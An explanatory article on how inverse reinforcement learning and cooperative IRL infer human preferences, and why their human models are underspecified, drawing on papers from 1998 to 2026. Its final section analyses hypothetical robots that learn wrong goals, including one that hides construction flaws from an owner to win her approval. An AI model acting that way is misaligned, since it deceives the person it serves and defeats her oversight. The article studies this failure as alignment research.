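# Underspecified human models in inverse reinforcement learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

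## How do machines infer what a person wants from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm takes a record of what someone did and estimates what that person was trying to achieve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stated the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied the first algorithms for it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), introduced in a 2016 paper of the same name by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, makes the inference part of a game that a person and a robot play together for the person's benefit. Both approaches need a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants produce their actions, and the theory behind each gives little guidance on which assumption to make.

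Engineers became interested in IRL because reward functions, the numerical scores by which a learning machine improves, are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to the traffic's and −1 for one that does the opposite. This leaves out the gap to the cars in front and behind, which needs more terms and more tuning. Recordings of people merging safely already exist, so engineers would like to extract the reward from those instead. The survey also describes a project that learned how an expert helicopter pilot traded off 24 features of flight, then used the learned reward to train a helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. A reward function can also still apply when a small change in the environment makes a copied habit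 useless.

### A journey home

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn to act well by trial and error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a commuter with two ways home. One is a direct train. The other has several changes and is slightly faster if she catches every connection, but slower if she misses one.

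A state is the situation a person is in at a given moment, such as standing on a platform at ten past six with the connecting train about to leave. An action is something she can do in that state, such as boarding, waiting or finding a taxi. Outcomes are partly random, since trains can run late, so a transition function gives the probability of each next state given the present state and her action. A reward function assigns each state and action a number for how good it is to her, perhaps −1 for every minute of travel and −5 for a missed connection. A policy is a rule that specifies which action she takes in each state, or the probability that she takes each one.

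Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The return of a journey is the sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy earns the highest return on average. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor together form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

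Nearly every human model also uses the optimal action value, Q*(s, a), which is the return the commuter can expect if she takes action a in state s and then makes the best available choice at every later step.

### The problem run backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy, or from a sample of the behaviour it produced, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. In Russell's formulation, an observer has a model of the environment and measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of what the agent could perceive, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell posed this problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. Two of their three algorithms require the entire policy, while the other needs only a finite set of observed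 trajectories, each a single run of states and actions.

They immediately ran into a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The commuter who takes the direct train every evening may dislike changing trains, want forty quiet minutes with a book, or dread arriving late. A reward of zero everywhere fits her behaviour equally well, because it makes every policy optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences between reward functions do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the observer never saw. If a strike closes the direct line, a commuter who wants quiet and one who dreads lateness may act differently, and an observer could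 not have distinguished them by watching any number of ordinary evenings.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit a person's behaviour, the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently. They offered the method as a heuristic, and the person's real reward need not be the one with the widest margin.

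Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued in 2007 that a single answer was the wrong thing to ask for. Their illustration is a small world of four states in which the expert's preferred action, taken in one particular state, leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward on any one of those three states explains why the expert keeps going there. So they kept all the candidates and gave each a probability, using Bayes' theorem:

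P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each reward function before observing any behaviour. It can include background knowledge, for instance that in most planning problems a few goal states matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all. The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of each reward function after observing the behaviour. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

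The middle term, the human model, gives the probability that someone with a given reward function would have acted as this person did. The observer needs this model to learn anything from behaviour. If the probability were the same under every reward function, the posterior would equal the prior however long the observer watched. Algorithms that aren't explicitly Bayesian also contain a human model. For example, Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's method gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward under their own Bayesian formula, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and fully known and that the prior favours rewards near zero.

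"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a human model that allows for mistakes. It assumes that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, that the expert follows a fixed rule that doesn't change with experience, and that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its optimal action value. A commuter trying out routes in her first week to see which is quicker would break the first two assumptions. The method was tested on randomly generated MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of simulated demonstrator, one that had nearly learned the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With both, it recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies it recommended lost less value. This is good evidence that the inference works when the demonstrator roughly fits the model,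 but the tests involved no people, so they don't show whether people fit it.

### Three standard human models

Most current IRL algorithms use one of three human models, which Skalse and Abate call the standard ones:

- Optimality: the person takes only actions with the highest optimal action value.
- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), so that better actions are likelier but every action is possible. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the better action wins, and a later section works through the numbers.
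- Maximum causal entropy: the person follows the policy that maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomising among actions. The bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, multiplied by a weight α.

The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models both make an action's probability grow exponentially with its value, but they define value differently. The Boltzmann model uses Q*, which assumes that the person will choose perfectly from the next step onward, however erratic the present choice. Maximum causal entropy includes the person's future randomising in the value of acting now. Skalse and Abate offer the commuter example as a rough justification for this. Someone with limited attention may well take the direct train, because a single slip would spoil the faster plan. The example fits the formula only loosely, though the entropy bonus does favour situations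 where several actions are about equally good, since choosing randomly there loses little value.

Small choices in the mathematics can attribute specific tastes to the person. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used an earlier version of the model, based on the entropy of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that in a random environment, this version counts the environment's unpredictability as part of the bonus and so implies that the person seeks out risk. In the train example, it would imply that the commuter likes unreliable services. The newer "causal" bonus fixes this by counting only the randomness in her own choices, given what she knows when she makes them.

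Gleave and Toyer say maximum causal entropy is popular partly because it scales to harder problems. When they wrote their primer, researchers had run Bayesian IRL only on fairly simple problems, such as small MDPs with discrete states, while methods based on maximum causal entropy had learned rewards for simulated robots with continuous movement. Another advantage they cite is that the model gives every action some probability, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under it, and the algorithm can treat a departure from the best action as a random mistake.

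Economists reached the same formula but explain choices differently. Their dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study things like how workers choose between job offers, give each option a private shock, a temporary plus or minus that the chooser feels and the analyst cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, with unit scale and zero mean) and the entropy weight is 1, the two models yield identical choice probabilities for the same reward and discount factor. If a commuter takes the slow train one Tuesday, she has made a mistake on Gleave and Toyer's reading, while on the economists' reading she had her reasons that evening and chose correctly. An assistant whose job includes catching mistakes needs to know which reading is right, but no log of states and actions can distinguish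 them.

### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin by asking what a robot should do once it has learned a person's reward function by watching her. People's behaviour often conveys a desire for coffee. A robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would want coffee for itself, but the person would like it to make coffee for her. The researchers therefore fix the robot's objective from the start as maximising the person's reward, and let learning affect only how well the robot can do it.

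*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also criticises plain IRL for assuming that the person does her task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her. The paper calls this demonstration by expert. But making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. She would do better to explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and show what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long, while the robot asks about the button with the steam symbol and tries making coffee itself. The standard IRL framework doesn't account for this kind of teaching and learning.

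A CIRL game is therefore a two-player game with identical payoffs, played by a human H and a robot R. Formally, it is a tuple (an ordered list) ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The paper uses the letter R for both the robot and the reward function.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world | where the cups, the beans and the two players are |
| A^H, A^R | the human's actions and the robot's actions | pour, point, fetch, ask |
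| T | the chance of each next state, given the state and both actions | the pot may boil over |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters, of which θ is the true one | strong, weak, or milky |
| R | the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | how good this cup is for someone who likes it strong |
| P₀ | the starting distribution over states and θ | how common each taste is |
| γ | the discount factor | how much sooner is better |

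A starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random from a distribution that both the human and the robot know, but only the human observes θ. At every step, both see the current state and act, each sees the other's action, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). A solution is a pair of policies. Both policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The optimal pair has the highest expected discounted reward. Because the reward is shared, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, without the rules having to specify either behaviour.

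Games in which two players hold different information are, in general, extremely hard to solve, because each must reason about everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because the only private information is the reward parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and who, at each step, gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable MDP, a decision problem for a single actor with some facts hidden. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current state, the robot's belief (its probability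 distribution over θ) and, for the human, θ itself, so the robot doesn't need to remember the rest of the history.

The single-actor problem is easier but still hard, because with ten possible values of θ and three human actions, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from for the human at every step.

In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely, and her policy is to make two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. She makes two staples. The robot's belief is now uniform between 0 and one third, with a mean of one sixth. Hadfield-Menell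 and colleagues prove that once the robot is acting alone, it does best to act as if θ equals that mean. Ninety staples are then worth 75, fifty of each 50, and ninety paperclips 15, so the robot makes staples.

With the same prior, the same two staples lead to a different estimate under a different human model. An expert demonstrator who simply makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment makes two staples whenever θ is below one half, so the robot's mean estimate is one quarter. In this example the robot makes staples under both models, despite the different estimates. Under either policy, the robot should infer θ by ordinary IRL with that policy as the human model.

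The theorem about beliefs describes the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both sides in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". They leave to future work the case in which several pairs of policies are equally good and the players must coordinate on one. The robot can update its belief correctly only if it knows which policy the person is following, and the definition of the game does not specify which policy a person follows without such an agreement.

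## In what sense are the human models underspecified?

The complaint that these human models are underspecified dates from 2016, the year CIRL appeared. On this view, CIRL has only an agent that knows the reward function in place of a proper model of a human. Plain IRL has even less, just an expert's policy or sample trajectories. By then, some researchers had added random noise to the expert's choices, but random noise is much simpler than the mistakes people actually make.

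The definition of a CIRL game includes no policy for the human. The optimal pair of policies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe does include one for an ideal human, but an actual owner of the robot may act differently. Critics have argued that, because of this gap, an assistant could be rewarded for manipulating the person it learns from, though that depends on how designers build the assistant.

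### A hundred apples

The word "underspecified" is often used for several faults that need different fixes. Suppose a bowl always holds apples and oranges, and a woman takes an apple from it every morning for a hundred mornings. A robot that does her shopping has to estimate which fruit she likes.

Suppose a robot watches a woman take an apple and tries to infer which fruit she likes. If its designers have assumed only that she knows what she likes, their model of her is underspecified. The assumption is probably true, but it doesn't determine how likely she is to take an apple. She might be eating her favourite fruit, leaving her favourite for her daughter, or taking apples because she has noticed the robot watching and wants it to buy more of them. The robot can't update its belief about her preferences until a designer chooses among these accounts.

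A designer might choose a model in which the person usually takes the fruit she prefers. Say that an apple lover has a 90% chance of taking an apple on any morning, and an orange lover a 10% chance. Each apple she takes then multiplies the odds that she prefers apples by nine. Starting from even odds, ten mornings of apples bring them to about 3.5 billion to one. But suppose she actually prefers oranges and, half asleep, takes whatever is nearest, and the apples are always at the front. The model is then misspecified, because it makes a definite claim about her behaviour that is false. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error, and the robot grows more confident every morning and keeps buying apples.

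A more careful designer would include both the account in which she likes apples and takes what she likes and the account in which she likes oranges and takes what is nearest. While the apples stay at the front, the two accounts give every pick the same probability. If the robot starts with 70% on the first account, it will still have 70% on it after ten thousand mornings, so her preference is unidentifiable from these data. Moving the oranges to the front would fix this problem, because the two accounts would then predict different picks. Other pairs of accounts predict the same picks from every possible bowl. For example, a woman who likes apples best and always takes what she likes most behaves exactly like a woman with the reverse preferences who always takes what she likes least.

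Designers can fix an underspecified model by specifying more about the person, though what they add may be false. They can detect a false model by finding behaviour that it predicts badly. If the reward is unidentifiable, they need a different kind of evidence or an assumption from outside the data. The 2016 complaint partly conflates these problems. According to it, a diverse enough prior would include a correct model of human irrationality, yet the human would still be underspecified. However, every hypothesis in such a prior makes definite predictions, so the remaining problem is unidentifiability.

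### Experts and teachers

CIRL is underspecified in the strict sense, since many different human policies satisfy its definition. The literature has concentrated on two. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a human "literal" if she only pursues her own reward, and "pedagogic" if she also chooses her actions to teach the robot what that reward is. A literal human gives what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert".

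Their office-supplies game shows how the two differ. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each.

A literal human makes two paperclips when θ is above 1/2 and two staples when it is below. If she makes two paperclips, the robot makes ninety more.

A pedagogic human takes the robot's turn into account. If she makes two paperclips, the pair will end up with 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. If she makes one of each, they will end up with 51 of each, worth 51 for any θ. Making two paperclips is therefore better only when θ is above 51/92, about 0.554. By the same calculation, making two staples is better only when θ is below 41/92, about 0.446. Between those values, she makes one of each.

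The same action therefore carries different information under the two models. If the human chooses two paperclips, θ is at least 0.5 under the literal model and at least 0.554 under the pedagogic model. If the human chooses one of each, θ is exactly 0.5 under the literal model but only somewhere near 0.5 under the pedagogic model.

Suppose that θ is 0.52. A literal human makes two paperclips, and the robot follows with ninety more, worth 46.8 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. A pedagogic human would have made one of each, giving up 0.04 on her own turn to gain 3.2 on the robot's. Ninety paperclips are the best reply to two paperclips under either model of the human, since the mean estimate of θ is 0.75 under the literal model and 0.78 under the pedagogic one. The loss therefore comes entirely from the literal human's choice not to teach, and not from the robot misreading her.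 The loss is small on average, since over all values of θ the pair earns 69 with a literal human and about 69.3 with a pedagogic one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that, in some CIRL games, if a robot responds optimally to an expert, the human's best response to that robot is to stop acting as an expert. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of demonstration by expert that their IRL systems depend on.

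They also tested a larger case in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. The expert demonstrator went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A teaching demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less value after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. But the researchers computed the teaching demonstrations to suit the IRL algorithm the robot was running. The result is good evidence that people could gain by teaching, but the simulation did not test whether or how people actually teach.

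A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and the human's teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her, and one that expects perfection has trouble because many rewards lead to the same perfect path and she cannot signal which one is hers. So even with a skilled teacher, the result depends on the rationality setting, which the definition of the game leaves to the designer.

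### More than one way to agree

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing the best pair of policies is different from solving the game, because it assumes that the two players agreed on the pair beforehand. A robot in the real world faces coordination problems and uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

Without that agreement, several conventions can be equally stable. In the office-supplies game, suppose the robot treats two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. A human who knows this does best by making two staples when she wants paperclips, and as long as she does, the robot does best by keeping the reversed code. The pair earns about 68.3 on average, one point below the best pair. But if a literal human meets a robot that uses the reversed code, they earn 24 on average. When θ is 0.9, she makes two paperclips and the robot makes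 ninety staples, which are worth 9 to her, while ninety paperclips would have been worth 81.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give an example in which the choice of convention is arbitrary. A person can press a blue or a red button to ask the robot for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours feels natural, but if she thinks the robot will fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue if she wants the red one. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle such ties by converging on whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Nothing in the mathematics of the game makes one convention stand out, so a designer has to supply that part from knowledge of people.

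### Writing the human in

Fisac and colleagues also tried to replace the ideal human with a more realistic one. They noted that the CIRL solution avoids an endless regress (the robot's belief about the human, her belief about its belief, and so on) only if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly beforehand. They dropped those assumptions and used a model from the psychology of teaching. The human is Boltzmann-rational, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the robot's belief, so she is more likely to take actions that give the robot useful information. The robot takes this into account when it interprets her actions. Fisac and colleagues call this interpretation pragmatic, by analogy with how a listener works out what a speaker means from what they chose to say.

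The value of the human's action is defined circularly, because it depends on what the robot will learn from the action, which depends on how likely she was to take it under each goal, which depends on its value. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last step, and at each step they look for action values and interpretations by the robot that are consistent with each other. They assume that the human can work out what the robot currently believes and that she sees its move before making her own. They treat her mistakes in estimating its belief as part of the random noise.

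In one test of the method, a human and a robot cook together in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. On her second turn she waits. A robot that assumes she acts literally can't infer the recipe from this, and the pair fail to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. Both robots see the same actions and differ only in their model of the human.

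In a game with four recipes, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time when the human's rationality parameter β was 5, compared with 46% for an expert demonstrator and an ordinary IRL robot. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. The robot's model of the human was correct in all of these simulations, including the value of β, so the results show how much a robot gains from having a good human model.

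*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the human model interchangeable. A Bellman update is the step in which a planning algorithm computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. In the original method, the coordinator had to search at each step through every rule linking the human's reward to her action. This search is unnecessary because each plan the algorithm evaluates for the robot already includes the robot's reply to each human action. The human knows her own reward, so the algorithm can calculate how good each action is for her and work out what she would do. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the original method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six in about 0.3 seconds.

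Once the algorithm has her action values, it doesn't have to assume that she picks the best action. It can use any known function from those values to probabilities, such as Boltzmann rationality, but somebody still has to choose the function. Such functions can describe many kinds of unreliable chooser. They can't describe the woman who takes whichever fruit is nearest, because her choice doesn't depend on the fruit's value. They also can't describe a person who misjudges how the robot will respond, because the values are calculated on the assumption that she knows the robot's plan.

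Malik and colleagues then varied the real human and the assumed human separately, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The "real" humans were still simulated. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair made the right dish.

| How the human acted | Robot assumed: pedagogic, rational | Robot assumed: pedagogic, noisy | Robot assumed: literal, rational | Robot assumed: literal, noisy |
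|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Literal, rational | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Literal, noisy | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Malik and colleagues conclude from these results that it matters a great deal whether the human teaches, and the rows support this. The columns give less support to the idea that the robot needs a pedagogic model. A robot that assumed a rational, literal human did as well with a teacher as the robots designed for teachers. Averaged over the four kinds of human, the first three robots succeeded 76% or 77% of the time. The robot that assumed a noisy literal human succeeded 66% of the time, though it was the best partner for that kind of human.

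In a pilot study, twelve people each worked with a "student" robot that expected teaching and an "observer" robot that expected only to watch. The researchers told them which was which. The student robot succeeded more often when there were five possible recipes, but there was no clear difference with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve preferred the student robot. Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot. This suggests that people may teach by habit, at least in a two-step game. But most of the participants were young men with a technical background, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

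### Which mistake costs more?

If a designer can't tell whether users will teach the robot, wrongly assuming that they will can do more damage than wrongly assuming that they won't. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human, who isn't trying to teach, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot begins with even odds and the human walks on the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal lowers the chance that grass is allowed to 1 in 3. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic concludes that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have crossed it if it were allowed. If she was in fact literal, that certainty is unjustified. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal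 one makes a milder error, because it moves toward the right conclusion but with too little confidence.

(Their "pedagogic robot" is Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot, one that assumes a pedagogic human.)

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about any game in which the two players share a payoff. From best to worst, the order of the pairs is:

1. pedagogic human with pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human with literal robot
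3. literal human with literal robot
4. literal human with pedagogic robot

The pedagogic robot is by definition the best reply to a pedagogic human, so a pedagogic human paired with it does at least as well as one paired with a literal robot. A pedagogic human chooses her behaviour to suit the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would. The literal robot is the best reply to a literal human, so a literal human does at least as well with it as with a pedagogic robot. Of the two mismatched pairs, the one with the pedagogic robot is therefore never better than the one with the literal robot. The proof requires only that the pedagogic human's teaching is no worse than not teaching, so she need not be optimal.

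This ranking gives only limited support for literal robots. A designer can choose the robot but usually not the human, and the ranking doesn't show whether a pedagogic robot gains more when users teach than it loses when they don't. Suppose a pedagogic robot earns 100 with users who teach and 50 with users who don't, while a literal robot earns 60 and 55. These numbers fit the ranking, but if half of all users teach, the pedagogic robot averages 75 and the literal robot 57.5. The theorem does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case.

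The experiment counts more strongly against the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan reanalysed data from an earlier study in which sixty people, recruited online, moved through small grid worlds. The goal was worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. One group earned points only for its own moves. The other group learned that another person would watch their demonstration and then play a separate grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. Participants in the teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

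Milli and Dragan then gave these demonstrations to simulated robots and recorded how often each robot's top guess was the true reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the non-teaching group than the literal robot did with the teaching group. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the teaching group, where the theory says the pedagogic robot should have done better. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment gave no sign that the pedagogic robot gains enough with people who teach to make up for its losses with literal users.

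The pedagogic model in this test was a leading model from cognitive science, and researchers had tuned it to these same demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suggest that it did worse because people differ in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot more than the literal one, and they found some evidence for this. Having the robot estimate how pedagogic each person is made no difference. They also found that a human model can predict people's actions more accurately and still leave the robot worse at inferring their rewards. The robot infers a reward by comparing how well different rewards explain what a person did, and a model that is better on average at predicting actions from a known reward can still distort that comparison.

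This evidence is limited because the people in the teaching group were preparing a demonstration for another person and never saw a robot respond. Someone who works with the same machine for months can learn how it interprets her and adjust. Still, in both Malik and colleagues' table and Milli and Dragan's data, a literal robot can do well with people who teach.

### Two answers from 2026

Researchers now usually call CIRL games assistance games. Most early ones were small. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes them as simple grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Two papers from July 2026 prove stronger results, each by making a definite assumption about the human.

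In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) defend the pragmatic robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

If a literal human wants both blocks at the side, her only good move is to place hers there. If she wants the other shape, either move is good and she picks one at random. She is therefore twice as likely to place a block at the side if she wants both there, so seeing that move at most doubles the odds a literal robot gives to that shape. If the robot began with a probability below one third for that shape, the probability stays below one half and the robot puts the last block on top. If she places her own block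 on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which makes the same wrong shape. A human who wants both blocks at the side then has no move that gets her that shape, however rational the robot takes her to be.

A pragmatic robot assumes that she anticipates how a literal robot would react and picks the move that serves her goal even slightly better. Under that assumption, a block at the side always means "both at the side" and a block on top always means the other shape. Neither signal hinders her goal. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games of this type, where every goal has its own signal that doesn't hinder it, a single round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies. Their algorithm computes the pair about as quickly as it could if the robot already knew the goal.

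Their reply to Milli and Dragan is that, however accurate its human model, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does and so gives her more control over the outcome. The block example makes it possible to check this. If the robot starts with a probability of one quarter for the shape with both blocks at the side, the chances of building the right shape are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
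|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 75% | 62.5% |
| Pedagogic human | 75% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the likelier shape, so it is right three times in four whatever the human does. The pragmatic robot goes wrong with a literal human who wants the likelier shape and starts at the side. The ranking that Milli and Dragan proved holds here, but the pragmatic robot still does better if more than a third of users signal in the expected way. The choice between the robots therefore depends on how many people signal that way, which neither proof establishes. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on a simulated version of the block task. They also show that when the imagined literal robot makes almost no random errors, the advantage of the right signal can become extremely small. The human in their model still notices it, because they take her rationality to the limit, but a real person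 might not.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let a human and an assistant learn to work together over many rounds. In each round the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward that the assistant can see. Her preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed in advance, so the assistant can't influence what she wants later.

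They prove that the pair's total reward can approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants that depend on the number of actions, that is about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 a round. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall shrinks to about √T, or 0.01 a round over the same 10,000 rounds. Nobody knows whether they could reach that rate without the code.

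The guarantee depends on her following a particular algorithm. In each round she has to compute a plan for both players from her past preferences and carry out her half of it. She also has to change plans rarely, so that the assistant has time to learn its half by trial and error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues complete the human model by prescribing what the human does, and a person would probably need software of her own to comply. The assistant's side is much less demanding, since it needs to know only its own actions, hers and the reward. But if the reward comes from her ratings, the designer needs a model of how her ratings relate to what she wants.

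## What happens when an assistant learns from a false human model?

If an assistant's human model is false, more evidence can take it further from what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by calling for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". The same year, participants in a colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described three cases in which a CIRL robot converges on the wrong purpose, even though it has a correct model of the world and gives some probability to the best reward function from the start.

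All three cases have the same cause. The robot interprets a real person's actions as if they came from the ideal human in CIRL's optimal pair of policies. Its world model may correctly predict that she will act differently, but the robot ignores that prediction when it updates its belief about θ.

### Circular choices, a hard puzzle and a flawed house

People sometimes make cyclic choices, especially when risk is involved. For example, when a robot offers a woman two options at a time, she might take A over B, B over C, and C over A. When it offers all three, she takes A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, A is worth 0 to her, B 10 and C 5. Under the second, B is worth 5 and C 10. Showing her all three options carries a penalty of 1.

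The robot assumes that she will pick whatever is best for her. It therefore values offering B and C at 10, because she will take the better one. It values offering all three at 9, and either pair that includes A at 7.5 on average. So the robot offers B and C, she takes B, and it concludes that the first reward function is correct. If it had offered all three, she would have taken C half the time, and it would have concluded that the second was correct. If it had offered A and B, she would have taken A, which is worthless under both reward functions, and the robot could have noticed that neither one describes her. But it expected that offer to be worth less than B and C. As long as it keeps offering B and C, she will keep taking B and the robot will keep reaching the same conclusion.

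In the second case, a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot knows the solution and knows that she can't find it, but it assumes she plays optimally. An optimal player who wanted the solution would find it unaided, so when she gives up, the robot concludes that she never wanted it. Suppose that solving the puzzle is worth 10 if she wants to solve it, that giving a hint carries a penalty of 1, and that the robot initially thinks she is as likely to want the solution as not. If it assumes optimal play, the hint is worth −1 whether or not she wants the solution. If it used what it knows about her ability, it would learn nothing from her giving up and would value the hint at 4. Allowing for random mistakes would reduce the error but not remove it, because the robot would still expect someone who wants the solution to find it more often than someone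 who doesn't.

In the third case, the robot builds houses, and the owner either approves each one or has it torn down. Four in five of its houses are flawless. It can build openly, leaving any flaws visible, or manipulatively, hiding them so that she never notices. An openly built house that she approves is worth 10, and any house she tears down is worth 0. The robot has two hypotheses about a manipulatively built house that she approves. The house is worth −100 if she hates being manipulated and 11 if she loves it.

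In the 2016 argument, the robot builds a manipulative house and relies on the human to reject it if it is flawed. She can't see the flaws, so she approves it, and over time the robot concludes that she loves manipulation. In a single round, however, the robot builds openly unless it already thinks the chance that she loves manipulation is above 8/11, or about 73%. An optimal player who hates manipulation would tear the manipulative house down, for a payoff of 0, and one who loves it would approve it, for 11. At even odds, that house is therefore worth 5.5, while an open house is worth 8, assuming that she tears down the one in five with visible flaws.

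Repeated play changes the result because, on the robot's assumptions, the human's response to one manipulative house would reveal her attitude for all later rounds. Testing her this way loses 2.5 in the first round and, at even odds, gains an average of 1.5 in every later round. Over three rounds, testing first is worth 24.5 and building openly every time is worth 24. The original claim also holds in a single round if the −100 applies only to flawed houses and she values a flawless manipulative house at 10. The manipulative house is then worth 9.5 at even odds.

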